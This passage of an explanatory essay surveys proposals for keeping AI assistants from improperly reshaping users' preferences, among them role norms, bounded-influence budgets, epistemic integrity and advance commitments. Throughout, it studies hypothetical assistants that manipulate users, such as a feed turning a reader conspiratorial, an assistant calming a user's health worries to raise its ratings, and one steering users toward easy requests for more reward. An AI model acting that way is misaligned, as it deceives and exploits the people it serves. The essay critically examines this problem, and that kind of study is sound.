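Covertness separates the three cases best, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. It is hard to say what a person has to know for an influence not to be covert. Bob sees every story but not how they were selected, and a selection of true stories can mislead. For example, a man who wants his friend to miss a flight might tell her about recent plane crashes. Yet Ines doesn't see how her teacher chose the pieces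 either, and even the designers of a recommender may not understand why it recommends what it does.

Open influence can also seem manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips. A son whose mother sighs that she will spend another Sunday alone knows she is trying to make him feel guilty. The paper therefore treats covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation.

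The remaining mark is harm. On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Applying this to Bob requires deciding whether Bob before or after the change judges if he is better off, which is the question the test was supposed to answer. The marks are still useful for finding cases that need attention. If a system gained from a change, planned it and concealed it, the change deserves suspicion even before anyone has decided whether it did harm.

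### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Perhaps an assistant should follow the norms of its role rather than the preferences a person has at any particular time, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes. A good nurse or lawyer doesn't simply do whatever a patient or client wants, and an assistant could likewise aim to be a good assistant.

They argue that developers already do something like this. Annotators usually apply the developer's guidelines instead of reporting what they would like to read, so their judgements are evidence about a standard. Developers could write better standards for assistance, then use RLHF or a written constitution to train models on judgements of how well the models meet those standards. An assistant would still learn what each user prefers, but it would learn separately how to act on those preferences.

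Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe part of the ideal. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what people want. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person choose without pretending to know which is best. It gives a person's values priority over passing requests, and lets those values change through "normatively acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, volition, or even drift".

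This would let an assistant teach Ines and stop it from soothing Alice to get a higher rating. But someone still has to decide what counts as "normatively acceptable", including whether thousands of true stories are an acceptable way to change Bob's outlook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what good assistance is.

An assistant with good norms may still have a reason to steer its user. Suppose it earns 9 points for each simple request it fulfils and 5 for each hard one. If it adds up points across requests, it gains by talking the user into making simple requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that can compare two courses of events only if the same requests arrive at the same times in both. Such an assistant would do its best with each request, but wouldn't prefer one series of requests to another.

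One could try the same device on Bob, replacing the requests with his cognitive states. The assistant could then no longer rank the 800 for converting him above the 100 for leaving him alone, because the two options involve different series of selves. It would have no reason to convert him, but also no reason to avoid doing so by accident, so it would also need a norm about accidental conversion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

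They propose setting the norms through a form of social contract, in which the people a system affects negotiate standards that nobody could reasonably reject. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly calls for public deliberation about which conceptions of well-being should guide models and which capacities models should cultivate in their users.

This is an improvement because it moves the choice from the designer to the public. Suppose people agreed that an assistant may hold a user to a ban on fast food for thirty days and must then ask again. Both Alices could accept that rule without anyone deciding which of them is right about burgers, much as drivers can accept a speed limit they wouldn't have picked. The rule's authority comes from the agreement, so no theory of Alice's true interests is necessary.

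Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people who can't agree can often each use a separate assistant with separate goals. Alice's earlier and later selves can't do that, because the earlier one wants the assistant to act on the later one. Assistants may also be changing the public that agrees on the norms. In one version of the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a society's norms partly follow what its members value. If norms respond to people as quickly as people respond to norms, the norms move at half the pace that technology and other outside pressures would otherwise set. If assistants also pull their users towards past values as fast as the assistants learn new ones, the norms move at a third of that pace.

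### Limits on how far and how fast people change

In Kanwal and Tran's approach, the assistant maximises its best estimate of how well the person's life goes, subject to conditions on how the person's preferences change over time. They call these conditions meta-preferences, though the designer sets them.

| Condition | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|
| inner coherence | limit the total conflict over time between the person's urges, goals, commitments and values |
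| reflective endorsement | limit how dissatisfied the person is, at the end, with the whole course of events |
| bounded influence | limit how far the person's preferences depart from those under a baseline policy |
| epistemic integrity | avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs on which preferences depend |
| empowerment | keep the person's options open when it is unclear what they want |

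Reflective endorsement uses the person's last cognitive state, so it has the same weakness as final reward. After their changes, Alice, Bob and Ines are all satisfied, so all three changes pass the test.

A change that makes a person's goals more coherent can still leave them worse off. Alice's urge for burgers initially conflicts with her concern for her health. An assistant can end the conflict by strengthening her resolve to resist the urge or by talking her out of the concern. Kanwal and Tran would prefer the first, since in their example a person revises a lower-level goal to serve a deeper commitment. But the measures of conflict they suggest, such as the distance between the actions that best serve two layers of goals, are the same whichever layer changes.

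Bounded influence has this form:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | policy], E[θₜ | baseline]), with Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

Here d is a distance between average cognitive states, B is a total budget and δ is a limit for each step. The total depends on both the size of a change and how long it lasts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a craze that moves someone by 0.5 for two days uses 1 unit of the budget. A new love of quartets that moves Ines by only 0.1 uses 365 units over ten years. The condition therefore restricts lasting changes the most, and these are the kind good teachers hope for.

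Because Δ compares averages, it also misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a feed is equally likely to move an undecided reader from 0.5 to 0 or to 1. The average stays at 0.5, so Δ is zero, even though the feed is certain to make the reader an extremist. A distance between whole distributions would detect the change.

The choice of baseline matters more. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational assistant with a human tutor. If the assistant changes Ines just as a good tutor would, its measured influence is zero. This result is sensible, but only because someone has already decided that a tutor's influence is the proper kind.

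The epistemic integrity condition works best in Bob's case. Suppose 2 per cent of official statements hide something serious. Bob first thought the figure was 5 per cent, and after reading thousands of true stories he thinks it is 60. His error has grown from 3 percentage points to 58, so the feed violates the condition even though its stories were true. Alice's assistant would also violate the condition if it led her to underestimate the risks of her diet, but not if she still knew the risks and had merely stopped minding them.

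Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone must still choose the limits, the baseline and the way to measure error. They concede that their conditions aren't uniquely correct, and that a baseline of no intervention would discourage the help people may need to leave a path shaped by addiction or discrimination. But others can inspect and dispute these choices. Anyone can object to a budget of 10 units, for example, while people may never discuss an objective hidden in the timing of feedback.

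*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes weakening an assistant's pull towards people's past values when the world changes. In its model, the environment E is the set of values that works best in present conditions, and people gradually learn to match it. If E moves steadily by 0.002 per step and the other settings are left at their defaults, a person without an assistant lags 0.04 behind E. An assistant that pulls them towards their past values doubles the lag to 0.08.

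The proposed remedy lets the strength of the pull, α, vary:

change in α = −η × α × (distance from the person's values to E)² + κ × (target − α).

When the person is far from E, α falls and the assistant lets them adapt. α returns to its target once they have caught up. For example, if the target is 0.5, κ is 0.1 and η is 0.4, a person who stays 1 unit away from E will face a pull of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

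The assistant would have to know where E is, and the model assumes that moving towards E is good. The paper acknowledges this as a serious limitation. If a society starts to abandon protections for human rights, an assistant built this way would do less to hold users who still believed in those protections to their old values, even though a strong attachment to those values might be a safeguard. In a town full of conspiracy theorists, natural Bob would count as poorly adapted. The model therefore replaces the difficult choice among Bob's selves with an assumption about the direction of society.

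### Help that is good enough

People help friends through divorces, conversions and changes of career without a formula. Carroll and colleagues see this as reason for cautious optimism. Even if no theory identifies the best way to help a changing person, an assistant might still make trade-offs that people find acceptable, just as countries hold elections despite the impossibility theorems about voting.

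This reply is a concession, but it still deserves weight, because whether help is acceptable is easier to judge than whether it is optimal and doesn't require a complete ranking. People who disagree about whether Alice should get her burger can agree that the assistant shouldn't secretly calm her fears to improve its ratings. But friends have advantages that an assistant lacks. They often know a person's history, they seldom profit when the person changes, and other friends can contradict them. A popular assistant with poor judgement can also repeat the same mistake with millions of people, far more than a friend could mislead.

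The obvious first step is to ask. When Alice orders her burger, the assistant can remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry. This may be all she needs. But the wording of a question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. Asking also can't settle a disagreement between a person's selves at different times, because only the present self can answer.

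An assistant could also honour commitments that people make in advance, as the sailors did when they kept Ulysses tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. Agreeing on the terms at the start, including how to cancel, would help. Suppose Alice's ban allows fast food with two days' notice. In the earlier discounting example, the burger's pleasure outweighs its later harm by 4 to 3 on the day, so she wants it. Two days ahead, the pleasure counts for 1.33 and the harm for 1.5, so she doesn't order it. But if she has come to care half as much about the harm to her health, that harm counts for only 0.75 two days ahead, and she orders the burger.

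The notice period therefore distinguishes a craving from a change of mind, which is often what we want to know, but it doesn't distinguish a good change of mind from a bad one. For example, if Alice's assistant had soothed her worries, she would calmly give notice and still eat the burger two days later.

Reversible steps are a third safeguard. Instead of signing a three-year lease for Nadia, the assistant could look for one-year leases, even if that takes 1 point off each year's score. She could then spend a year in the flat and two in the village house. Scored by her preferences in each year, this plan gets 15 − 3 = 12, which is better than three years in either home.

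However, keeping options open isn't neutral. Nadia now wants the flat for all three years, and a short lease leaves the decision about the last two to her later self, who will choose the village. Likewise, Alice can lift a reversible ban on fast food when she is hungry. Some steps, such as having a child, can't be made reversible. Waiting can also close options. A child who puts off learning the piano until she is sure she will like it may never play well.

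Finally, an assistant can disclose its influence. Bob's feed could tell him that it selects stories about cover-ups because he reads them to the end, that most official statements hide nothing, and that readers like him tend to grow more suspicious. If he learned this early, he might look elsewhere. But disclosure requires developers to know how their system affects people, and they often don't. It also works best before the change has happened. If the later Bob learned that the stories had changed him, he might reply that they had helped him see the truth, and Ines would say the same of her teacher.
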